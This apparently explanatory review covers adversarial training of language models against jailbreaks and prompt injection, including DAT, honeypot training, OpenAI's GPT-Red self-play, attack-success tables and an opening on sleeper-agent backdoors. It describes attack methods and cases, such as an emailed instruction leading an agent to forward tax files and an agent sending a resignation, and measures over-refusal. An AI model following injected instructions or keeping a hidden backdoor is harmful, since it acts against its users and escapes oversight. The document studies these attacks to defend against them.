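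In *MixAT* (2025), a language model paraphrases each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the training algorithm then applies continuous perturbations to the paraphrase's embeddings. A more compute-intensive variant also includes some GCG attacks. In its developers' tests on 40 requests, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests to Llama3-8B and 5% of requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 90% and 100% for the undefended models. When the developers generated all the training attacks in advance from the original Llama3-8B, instead of during training, the failure rate of the basic version rose from 25% to 52.5%.

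Hu and colleagues tested the same downloadable GCG variants with a different set of attacks and found failure rates of 77% and 75%. They also used different requests and scoring, but almost all of the increase came from one attack that the earlier tests didn't include.

### The gap in data coverage

CAT, LAT and MixAT all start from a fixed list of harmful requests and search for the worst change near each one. If the list contains a request written as an English command, CAT prepares the model for harmful perturbations of that command, but the same request might also come in Zulu or as a question about how people did it in the past. These versions are ordinary text that anyone could write without access to the model, and they may lie far from every training example.

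Hu and colleagues describe the problem with two averages of the worst-case loss. The population risk is the average over the requests found in real language, and the empirical risk is the average over the training set. Adversarial training minimises the empirical risk, but a low empirical risk is weak evidence of a low population risk if the training set is small and uniform. Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, which suggests that the shortage of examples is worse in adversarial training than in normal training.

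They also distinguish two types of harmful prompt. A model-specific prompt, such as a GCG suffix, exploits a peculiarity of one network and often fails on others. A data-specific prompt is text that would naturally come before a harmful answer, and it tends to work on many models because developers train them on much of the same text. Finding the worst embedding perturbation mainly addresses model-specific prompts, so addressing data-specific prompts requires a better sample of language.

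### How distributional adversarial training works

Most language models predict an answer from a request. DAT needs the reverse, a way to generate requests that might have led to a given answer. A diffusion language model can do this because it learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, rather than only at the end. Researchers can fix the answer, leave the space before it blank and have the model fill in the request, a procedure called inpainting. Hu and colleagues use LLaDA-8B, a publicly available diffusion language model, and proceed as follows:

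1. They take harmful behaviours from the training portion of HarmBench, a public benchmark, each with an answer that begins to comply.
2. LLaDA generates 1,000 possible requests for each answer.
3. The model they want to protect responds to every request, and StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scores how harmful each response is.
4. They keep the 16 most effective requests per behaviour, 1,600 in total.
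5. During training, they perturb the embeddings of each request as in CAT, with 20 gradient steps for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. They limit the number of steps but not the size of the perturbation.
6. They update the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and a refusal likelier, while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to those of the original.

The full objective, to be minimised over the model's weights, is

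L = E[ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ × KL

Here y is the harmful answer, x a generated request, δ the perturbation and r the refusal. E is the average over harmful answers and the requests generated for them. KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from the original ones, and λ is the weight of that penalty. The two logarithms also had separate weights in the training runs.

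As a simplified example, suppose the model responds to a perturbed request with the harmful answer 60% of the time and the refusal 10% of the time. The expression inside the maximum is then ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 = 1.79. If training changes the probabilities to 5% and 80%, the expression falls to −2.77. DAT differs from CAT in the outer average, which determines the requests the model is trained on.

### What the 2Mε bound assumes

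Hu and colleagues support their method with a theorem. R_pop is the average worst-case loss over real requests that lead to harmful answers, and R_diff is the same average over the diffusion model's requests. The theorem states that

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

The loss always lies between −M and M. The theorem also assumes that the generated requests differ from real ones by at most ε, averaged over harmful answers. For each harmful answer, the difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of requests.

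The proof starts with a single harmful answer. If the two distributions are a distance d apart, moving a share d of the probability from some requests to others turns the first into the second. The loss differs by at most 2M between any two requests, so the move changes the average loss by at most 2Md. Averaging over all harmful answers gives the bound 2Mε.

With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1. With ε = 1, the limit is 10, which is the full range of the loss, so the theorem doesn't constrain the difference at all. Hu and colleagues don't measure ε, which would require knowing the real distribution of requests, and it might not be small. For example, if 20% of the real requests behind each answer were in languages that the generator never used, ε would be at least 0.2.

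The training procedure also departs from the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a bounded loss, but log-probabilities have no fixed limit. Clipping the loss would impose one, but Hu and colleagues removed the loss thresholds in CAT because the models became more robust without them. The theorem also assumes random samples from the diffusion model, whereas training used the 16 most effective of 1,000. It assumes that harmful answers are drawn in proportion to how often they occur in real language, but the experiments took them from a benchmark. Finally, the theorem's loss uses the exact worst perturbation, which training only approximates with 20 or 40 gradient steps.

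Even with a perfect generator, R_pop would give little weight to rare kinds of request because it is an average, and attackers can choose those requests. If 1% of real requests for something were in the past tense, a random sample of 16 would include a past-tense request only 15% of the time. Selecting the most effective requests could raise that chance, but is not guaranteed to. A model could therefore have a low average loss and still fail whenever someone used the past tense.

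### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a different benchmark from the one used in training. They ran GCG, PAIR (for 20 rounds per behaviour) and three other attacks. "Best-of-N" tried 1,000 versions of each request with random changes such as scrambled letters and capitals. "Direct" sent the unaltered request 1,000 times, since a model's answers vary. "Inpainting" used a set of 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. An attack counted as successful if any attempt produced an answer that scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

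These are the percentages of behaviours on which each attack succeeded:

| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, undefended | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
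| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, undefended | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

DAT's failure rate was less than half that of the best earlier defence on Llama3-8B and about a quarter of it on Qwen2.5-14B. Both parts of the method contributed. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the generated requests without perturbing the embeddings, inpainting succeeded on 23% of behaviours and best-of-N on 88%. With CAT alone, inpainting succeeded on 88% and best-of-N on 0%.

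Increasing the number of generated requests per behaviour from one to 16 also lowered the success rate of inpainting on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. The choice of requests mattered even more than their number. Among models equally willing to answer harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective requests per behaviour left a success rate of 22%, while training on the 16 least effective left 61%, which was worse than training on a single effective one. Hu and colleagues conclude that training requires data-specific prompts. However, they selected the prompts by their effect on the target model, so the experiment shows that effective prompts are more useful than ineffective ones, not that they must resemble natural language.

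### Over-refusal as a measured cost

XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Llama3-8B complied with 66.0% of them before DAT and 46.4% afterwards. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. CAT, LAT and MixAT reduced compliance on Llama3-8B by similar amounts. The circuit-breaker model complied with 67.2%, but its developers included XSTest in its training data, so that figure can't show how it treats new harmless requests.

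The drop in compliance after adversarial training depends heavily on how researchers measure it. For the MixAT variant of Llama3-8B, Hu and colleagues report 45.6% compliance, close to the 47.6% that MixAT's developers report. For the undefended model, however, Hu and colleagues report 66% and MixAT's developers report 98%. The same training therefore appears to reduce compliance by about 20 percentage points in the first evaluation and 50 in the second.

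This damage barely shows in scores on general knowledge tests. Llama3-8B scored 63.9% on MMLU after DAT, compared with 63.8% before. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such tests usually omit the chat format that marks a user's turn and the assistant's reply, so a model that refuses too often in conversation can still do well on them. Qwen2.5-14B did lose some accuracy after DAT, including 4.6 points on a set of school science questions.

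Developers can trade some protection for fewer refusals. At every level of XSTest compliance Hu and colleagues tested, DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT or MixAT. But when they set DAT to comply with harmless requests about as often as the original model, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods.

Refusals of harmless requests may also be concentrated in particular subjects. *CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to rewrite harmful requests, then trains a defender on the results. The defender refused too many harmless requests involving fiction, games and role-play, which are also common disguises for harmful requests. These refusals would affect novelists much more than people who want help with spreadsheets.

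### Whether the gap has closed

Hu and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their title, which says that DAT closes the gap. DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from the inpainting attack, which uses the same method as DAT's training data. Without inpainting, the share of behaviours broken by at least one attack must lie between the highest success rate of any single remaining attack and the sum of those attacks' rates. On Llama3-8B this gives 4% to 10% for MixAT and 8% to 18% for DAT, so MixAT may well be more robust. On Qwen2.5-14B the ranges are 5% to 7% for MixAT and 5% to 8% for DAT, so the two are effectively tied. The experiments on the number and choice of requests also used inpainting to measure success.

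The result is still useful because the test behaviours came from a different benchmark, so DAT did more than memorise its training requests. Prompts that the diffusion model wrote for Llama3-8B also worked on other models more often than GCG or best-of-N prompts did, which supports the view that they exploit a weakness the models share. The attack succeeds on at least three-quarters of the behaviours under every earlier defence, so it is worth defending against. But a fair test of wider coverage would use rewordings from a source unrelated to the training generator.

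Hu and colleagues introduce the problem with two examples, past-tense requests and translations, but test neither. They also do not test conversations in which an attacker approaches a harmful request over several turns. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, finds that such attacks work partly because most safety training data consist of short, single exchanges. DAT's training data have the same limitation. The examples were at most 128 tokens long, roughly 100 words, which makes them very different from a long conversation.

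Researchers in this field often train and test on similar attacks. *CHASE* notes that R2D2's developers trained and tested on GCG, and that work on CAT relied on continuous perturbations for both. The claim about CAT is too strong, since Xhonneux and colleagues also tested GCG and PAIR. Still, the range of test attacks is often small. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), which develops a variant of CAT, four of the six test attacks add a suffix to the request.

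Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are also small, older models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) studied Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These models resisted most attacks and almost all fixed disguises, but attacks that adapted over repeated attempts succeeded reliably.

Another way to improve the training data is to reweight the existing examples. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. WARDEN takes about as much compute as CAT and lowers attack success rates. However, if the dataset lacks a type of request, such as requests in Zulu, reweighting can't add it.

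### Harmful answers that training never rehearses

DAT varies the requests but keeps a fixed harmful answer for each behaviour. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this makes the training too narrow, because real jailbreaks can produce a harmful answer as direct instructions, a story, computer code or text in another language. Their method drops the fixed answer and learns several perturbations at an early layer. It measures the average shift that each one causes in a later layer's activations and maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is larger when the shifts are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The model then learns to refuse under all the perturbations. Chen and colleagues report that the perturbations produced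 more varied harmful answers and that the trained models resisted jailbreaks better, in tests that included translated requests and requests disguised as code.

A related weakness appears after a model has started to comply. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, took 59 compliant answers from the original Qwen2.5-14B, gave the DAT version the first few tokens of each and let it continue. With these openings, the DAT model was much less likely to refuse and often continued the harmful answer or produced broken text. Someone who runs a downloaded model can force such an opening, and an attack might also lead the model to write one itself.

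The reason is that the loss covers only two answers for each request. It raises the probability of every token in the refusal and lowers the probability of every token in the sample harmful answer. If the model starts a different harmful answer, the loss doesn't directly specify what should come next. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always stops complying after a particular compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently. In a real network, these predictions depend on shared weights, so training on one opening may improve the response to another, but the theorem shows that the loss doesn't guarantee this.

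Their alternative, adversarial self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The "student" receives the attacked request and writes an answer. The "teacher" receives the original request, which it would normally refuse, and calculates probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including at points where the student has already begun to comply. The resulting model recovered more often than the DAT model at every length of forced opening tested. Self-distillation also had a lower failure rate than DAT on two base models when the researchers counted a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded. It still produced too many refusals of harmless requests.

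### Inserted content in text-scoring models

The attacks used in training also matter for models that score text instead of writing it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied retrievers (which find passages relevant to a search), rerankers (which put those passages in order) and the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A successful attack is easier to define for these models than for a chatbot, because nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. For example, an attack succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to the top of the search results.

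Tamber and colleagues trained the same models against several kinds of attack and tested each version on all of them. In the token-swap attack, a program replaces tokens in an irrelevant passage, in up to 512 steps, until the passage ranks first. In the sentence-insertion test, the attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raises its score. The rerankers gave these results:

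| Attack used in training | Token swaps: success rate | Token swaps: average steps | Inserted sentence: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
| Token swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 97.6% | 76 | 20.1% |
| Inserted content | 100% | 52 | 0.2% |
| Combination | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on token swaps nearly tripled the number of steps an attacker needed but gave no protection against inserted sentences. Training on inserted content almost eliminated that weakness but made token-swap attacks slightly easier. Training on embedding perturbations, the basis of CAT, helped little against either attack. Training on all three, plus simple spelling and word changes, gave good protection against both attacks.

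Robustness did transfer in some cases. Reward models trained on inserted content also became harder to fool with token swaps, and the average number of steps needed to fool them rose from 94 to 142. Whether robustness transfers therefore depends on the model as well as the attack, and chatbots may behave differently again. Tamber and colleagues also found little or no loss of ordinary performance. The combined reranker ranked normal passages slightly better than the one without adversarial training. Over-refusal may therefore result more from teaching a model to refuse than from adversarial training in general.

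### Training with honeypots

No training method blocks every attack, so a developer might also try to make the remaining failures less harmful. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey et al., 2026) describes a way to train models to give useless answers when their defences fail. These answers, called honeypots, look harmful to an automated judge but contain nothing an attacker could use, for example because their steps make no sense. An attacker who relies on such a judge to sort through thousands of attempts would collect many worthless answers.

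The training penalises both harmful answers and honeypots, so the model should still refuse if it can. An extra loss makes honeypots likelier than harmful answers:

preference loss = −log σ( β × (s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m) )

Here s is an answer's average log-probability per token, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the strength of the preference, and m is a required margin. With β = 1 and m = 0, the loss is 0.69 when the two answers have the same average log-probability, and it falls to 0.13 when the honeypot's is 2 higher.

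Simko and colleagues generated the honeypots with a publicly available "uncensored" variant of the Qwen-3 8B model, which answers requests that the original would refuse. HarmBench's judge flagged 90.6% of them as harmful, compared with 96.2% of the truly harmful answers. Human raters, however, gave the honeypots an average of 1.50 for usefulness to an attacker on a scale from 0 to 4, and the harmful answers 3.38. StrongREJECT, the judge in Hu and colleagues' experiments, flagged 84.3% of the honeypots. Some of the attacks counted as successful in those experiments may therefore have produced nothing useful. Simko and colleagues designed their honeypots to mislead judges, though, so ordinary answers should cause fewer errors.

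Simko and colleagues added honeypots to circuit breakers and to a simpler defence that lowers the probability of harmful answers. They tested both on Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, using attacks on the embeddings and an attacking model that improved through reinforcement learning. Averaged over several judges, the attack success rate fell in seven of the eight combinations of defence, model and attack. It rose only when the attacking model targeted Llama-3 with circuit breakers, from 47.4% to 54.6%. The researchers had chosen the strength of the honeypot training using embedding attacks, and the setting that worked best against those was apparently wrong for the attacking model.

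The attacks that still succeeded also produced less useful answers. For Qwen-3 with circuit breakers, the learning attacker obtained usable harmful answers in 44.4% of cases without honeypot training and 8.3% with it. The judge behind these figures had instructions to treat honeypots as unusable, which favours the method, but human ratings for the same model and attacker also fell, from 1.95 to 0.84. Accuracy on standard tests fell by at most about 1.5 points. Honeypot training gave no consistent improvement, however, against attackers who optimised the model's input embeddings directly for usable harmful content.

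## Adversarial training of deployed assistants against prompt injection

AI companies also train their commercial assistants on attacks. These products read email, browse the web and act for their users, so prompt injection by outsiders is a major concern. OpenAI published accounts of its training method in December 2025 and July 2026. Google used adversarial fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5, tested the result with adaptive attacks and combined the training with other defences. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting low success rates for many kinds of injection, though the rates vary enormously between tests.

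### Why assistants follow instructions in the text they read

An assistant receives the developer's system prompt, the user's request, and any content it has fetched, such as an email or a web page, as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the network forces it to follow instructions in one part and ignore those in another. It has to learn this distinction in training, much of which rewards it for following instructions.

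OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to summarise their unread emails. One email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to read that email to do its job, and if it treats the instruction as a request from the user, it sends the documents.

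A rule to ignore every instruction in an email or web page would stop this attack, but it would make the agent much less useful. People ask assistants to fill in forms according to the printed directions, or to work through a task list in a shared document. The model has to judge whether its user would want it to follow a particular instruction, which is easier to teach with examples than to write down as a rule.

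The damage a prompt injection can cause depends on what the assistant can do. A chatbot that only writes text might produce a misleading summary. The agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, clicks and types as the user would, so a successful injection could make it send an email, move money or delete files. The user may not notice, because the final reply can look normal and few people read the long log of an agent's actions.

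### The training loop for OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI automated its red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker, and then trained the browser agent on the attacks this model found. The loop works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives a harmful goal, such as making the browser agent send an email or a bank transfer.
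2. While reasoning about the goal, it writes a candidate injection and submits it to a simulator.
3. The simulator runs the browser agent as though it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker model more likely to use strategies that succeeded.
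6. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent to ignore the injections and keep to the user's task, giving priority to attacks that still work.
7. The search continues against the new version.

Steps 1 to 5 correspond to the inner search in adversarial training of image classifiers, and step 6 is the outer update. An attacker targeting an image classifier can compute how each pixel affects the loss, but the success of a prompt injection may depend on something the agent does dozens of steps after reading it. Reinforcement learning can handle this delay because it needs only a score at the end of each attempt.

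OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because the record in step 3 includes the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports, and some of its attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

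In December 2025 OpenAI gave all Atlas users a browser agent trained this way. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. The company published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Self-play with GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model, GPT-Red, trained by self-play against a varied group of defending models that learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure that meets the scenario's definition of a successful attack. The defenders earn a reward for both resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the second condition, a defender could score perfectly by doing nothing. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

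Each training scenario specifies which material the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a software tool. OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest post-training runs. It then used the finished model to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because a model trained to attack other models would be useful to criminals.

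To test whether GPT-Red's skill extended beyond its training scenarios, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from an existing prompt-injection challenge and compared GPT-Red's results with those of human red-teamers. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while the human red-teamers found one in 13%. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side made, so some of the difference may come from GPT-Red making more attempts. Even so, a developer relying only on the human testers would have thought GPT-5.1 much safer than it was. GPT-Red also made a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office cut its prices and cancel another customer's order.

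GPT-5.6 Sol, a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

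In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. An indirect injection arrives in material from a tool, such as an email or a web page, so it threatens people whose assistants read text written by strangers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the average success rate in OpenAI's indirect tests was 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for two related models, Terra and Luna. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its much-quoted direct rate of 0.05%. OpenAI has therefore come closer to solving direct injection than indirect injection, which is the problem facing Atlas users.

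The 0.05% figure is also limited because OpenAI measured it with the same attacker that had produced the training attacks, although in scenarios kept out of training. The tests of DAT on small open models had a similar weakness. A more demanding test would train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure its success rate again. OpenAI says that more self-play training uncovered new threats that could break existing models, which suggests that a retrained attacker would succeed more than 0.05% of the time.

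OpenAI says that the training left ordinary capabilities unaffected and that it also tested for over-refusal, but it gives no scores for either. Adversarial training against jailbreaks often causes over-refusal. Training against prompt injection may plausibly avoid this, because the model has to learn to continue its user's task, which the self-play reward reinforces, rather than to refuse its user. Tamber and colleagues' text-scoring models, which never had to learn refusals, also lost little ordinary performance.

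### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, by sending another email or changing the text on a web page. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% chance per try, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.95^10, or 60%, so at least one succeeds 40% of the time. Low rates also add up:

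| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

By the same formula, the 3.77% indirect rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would become 32% over ten tries and 98% over 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts an 86% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and nearly 100% in 200. The measured rate for 200 attempts was 78.6%, lower than the prediction for ten.

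This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that injections succeed 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate per try is 5%, but ten tries succeed in only 33% of scenarios, and no number of tries can raise that above 50%. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure, as GPT-Red does, has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. Developers therefore have to measure the risk from a persistent attacker directly, rather than calculate it from the single-try rate.

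In the same Opus 4.6 results, attack success depended heavily on the setting. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment even without safeguards, while in the graphical interface the attack success rate within 200 tries was 57.1% even with them.

### What has changed since the Second Key Update

Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. This rate comes from a crowd-sourced red-teaming competition and covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks, but that total depends on how many people took part and how long they spent, so the success rate within a fixed number of tries is more useful for comparing models.

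Anthropic has since reported much lower rates. The Decoder gives results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 tries in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rates for two other Anthropic models were 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

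The available comparison for Google's models comes from a competitor, Anthropic. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a benchmark that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The summary lists attack success rates of up to 75.6% for Gemini models after 100 tries, and near zero for Mythos Preview. It is not fully reliable, as it gives Mythos Preview's single-try rate as both 0.1% and 0.6%.

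| Model | Test | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injections | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injections | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct injections | Average per attempt | 0.05% |
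| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injections | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Gemini models | Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card | 100 | Up to 75.6% |

Only rows that share a test can be compared fairly. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence that Opus 5 resists this set of attacks better than its predecessor. Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% don't show which model is safer, because different attackers produced the two figures in different scenarios and with different numbers of tries. The drop from one half within ten tries to 2.0% within 15 also compares different tests. It is so large that some of it is probably real, but the Gray Swan test may also be easier than the competition, in which people kept inventing new attacks.

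The result of zero in 129 also leaves some room for failure. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true attack success rate of up to 2.3% would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time. That assumption is generous, because attackers choose their scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

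Another difficulty is that a product's score reflects both the trained model and the filters around it. Anthropic separates the two for its Chrome extension by reporting results for each model without safeguards, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. Its internal attacker tries and combines many injection techniques, but these are already known to work, so the test cannot show how the extension would handle a new one.

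### How the judge and the attack budget affect the score

The measured attack success rate also depends on what counts as a success. This is often simpler to decide for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because a log shows whether the agent took an unauthorised action, such as sending an email. But a test that counts an attack only if the agent's final reply gives the user no sign of it will produce a lower rate than one that counts every unauthorised action.

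Measured jailbreak success rates can depend largely on the judge. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* had five AI models from different companies judge the same 6,840 attempts. The strictest labeled 20.0% of them harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. The study therefore counted an attempt as successful only when at least four judges agreed. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the attempts that a faster scorer had flagged during the attack met this standard.

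A faulty judge can create an apparent difference between models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first judged answers with a program that looked for standard refusal phrases. This gave an attack success rate of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model judged the same answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The program had counted at least 49 refusals by the newer model as successful attacks because they contained curly apostrophes and it recognised only straight ones. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked the language model's judgments against human ratings, so the corrected rates are provisional.

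Using part of the attack budget on weak attacks lowers a test's average success rate. In the study with five judges, the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, but the average over all attempts on that model was 2.0%, because 70% of them used fixed disguises that almost never worked. A real attacker would use the strongest method. OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 are also averages over all attempts, so some attacks may work much more often than those rates suggest.

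A larger budget doesn't always help the attacker. In the same study, most successes came within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. According to *SoK*, an attack with a high success rate also may not work consistently when repeated. The number of tries is only one part of a budget, and the attacker's skill can matter more, as the gap between GPT-Red and the human red-teamers suggests.

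### Whether training raises the attacker's costs faster than the defender's

Casper and Mindermann credit developers with making safeguards much harder to break, and falling attack success rates at OpenAI and Anthropic support this view. Others give more weight to the determined attackers who still get through. The two sides mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about whether harder attacks will deter the attackers who matter most, and whether developers have the resources to keep making attacks harder.

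If each try succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs an average of 1/p tries for each success. Lowering p from 5% to 0.5% raises that average from 20 tries to 200. At ten cents a try, the average cost of a success rises from $2 to $20, which would stop a casual attacker but not a thief who expects to steal $1,000. To make that theft unprofitable, the developer would have to push p below 0.01%. The indirect rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is several hundred times higher than that. However, the value of a real attack and the cost of a try vary widely.

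Developers and attackers both benefit from reusing their work. A developer pays for training once and protects every user of the model, while an attacker who finds a working injection can put it on a web page that thousands of agents will visit. Attackers can also practise in private, so a company that blocks accounts after several suspicious attempts would see only the final, successful one. GPT-Red, for example, tested its attacks on a simulation of the vending machine before using them on the real one.

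Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that the cost of getting around safeguards is falling relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. But their examples are data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, which provide little evidence about the cost of a prompt injection. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* provides more relevant evidence: freely available models running on local hardware found more than 3,000 successful jailbreaks of three Anthropic models without a human expert. Defenders also have to cover every route, while an attacker needs only one, and *SoK* gives this as a reason why research on defences lags behind research on attacks.

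OpenAI's experience is more encouraging for defenders. GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each new model, and failures fell sixfold within four months, which is fast. But OpenAI used more computation to train each successive attacker and has not published the cost, so it is impossible to say whether attackers' costs rose faster than its own. Gains may also fail to carry over from one model to the next. Two types of jailbreak attack succeeded 8.19% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against the older Fable 5. The tests of Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model, which may account for part of the increase.

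Neither OpenAI nor Google expects training to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also rejects the idea that a company can solve it and move on. OpenAI therefore also tries to limit what a successful injection can do. It advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks, and the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it makes a purchase or sends an email. The user can then block an action caused by an injection, provided they read the request before approving it.

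## Safety training applied to a model with a planted backdoor

Adversarial training corrects only the failures that someone finds. OpenAI's attacker model could keep trying injections until one worked, but a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. A developer who doesn't know the trigger may never produce it. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, applied the usual safety training and found that the backdoors survived. Later researchers have reproduced this result in some models but not in others, and several teams have proposed ways to detect or remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

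### The two backdoors

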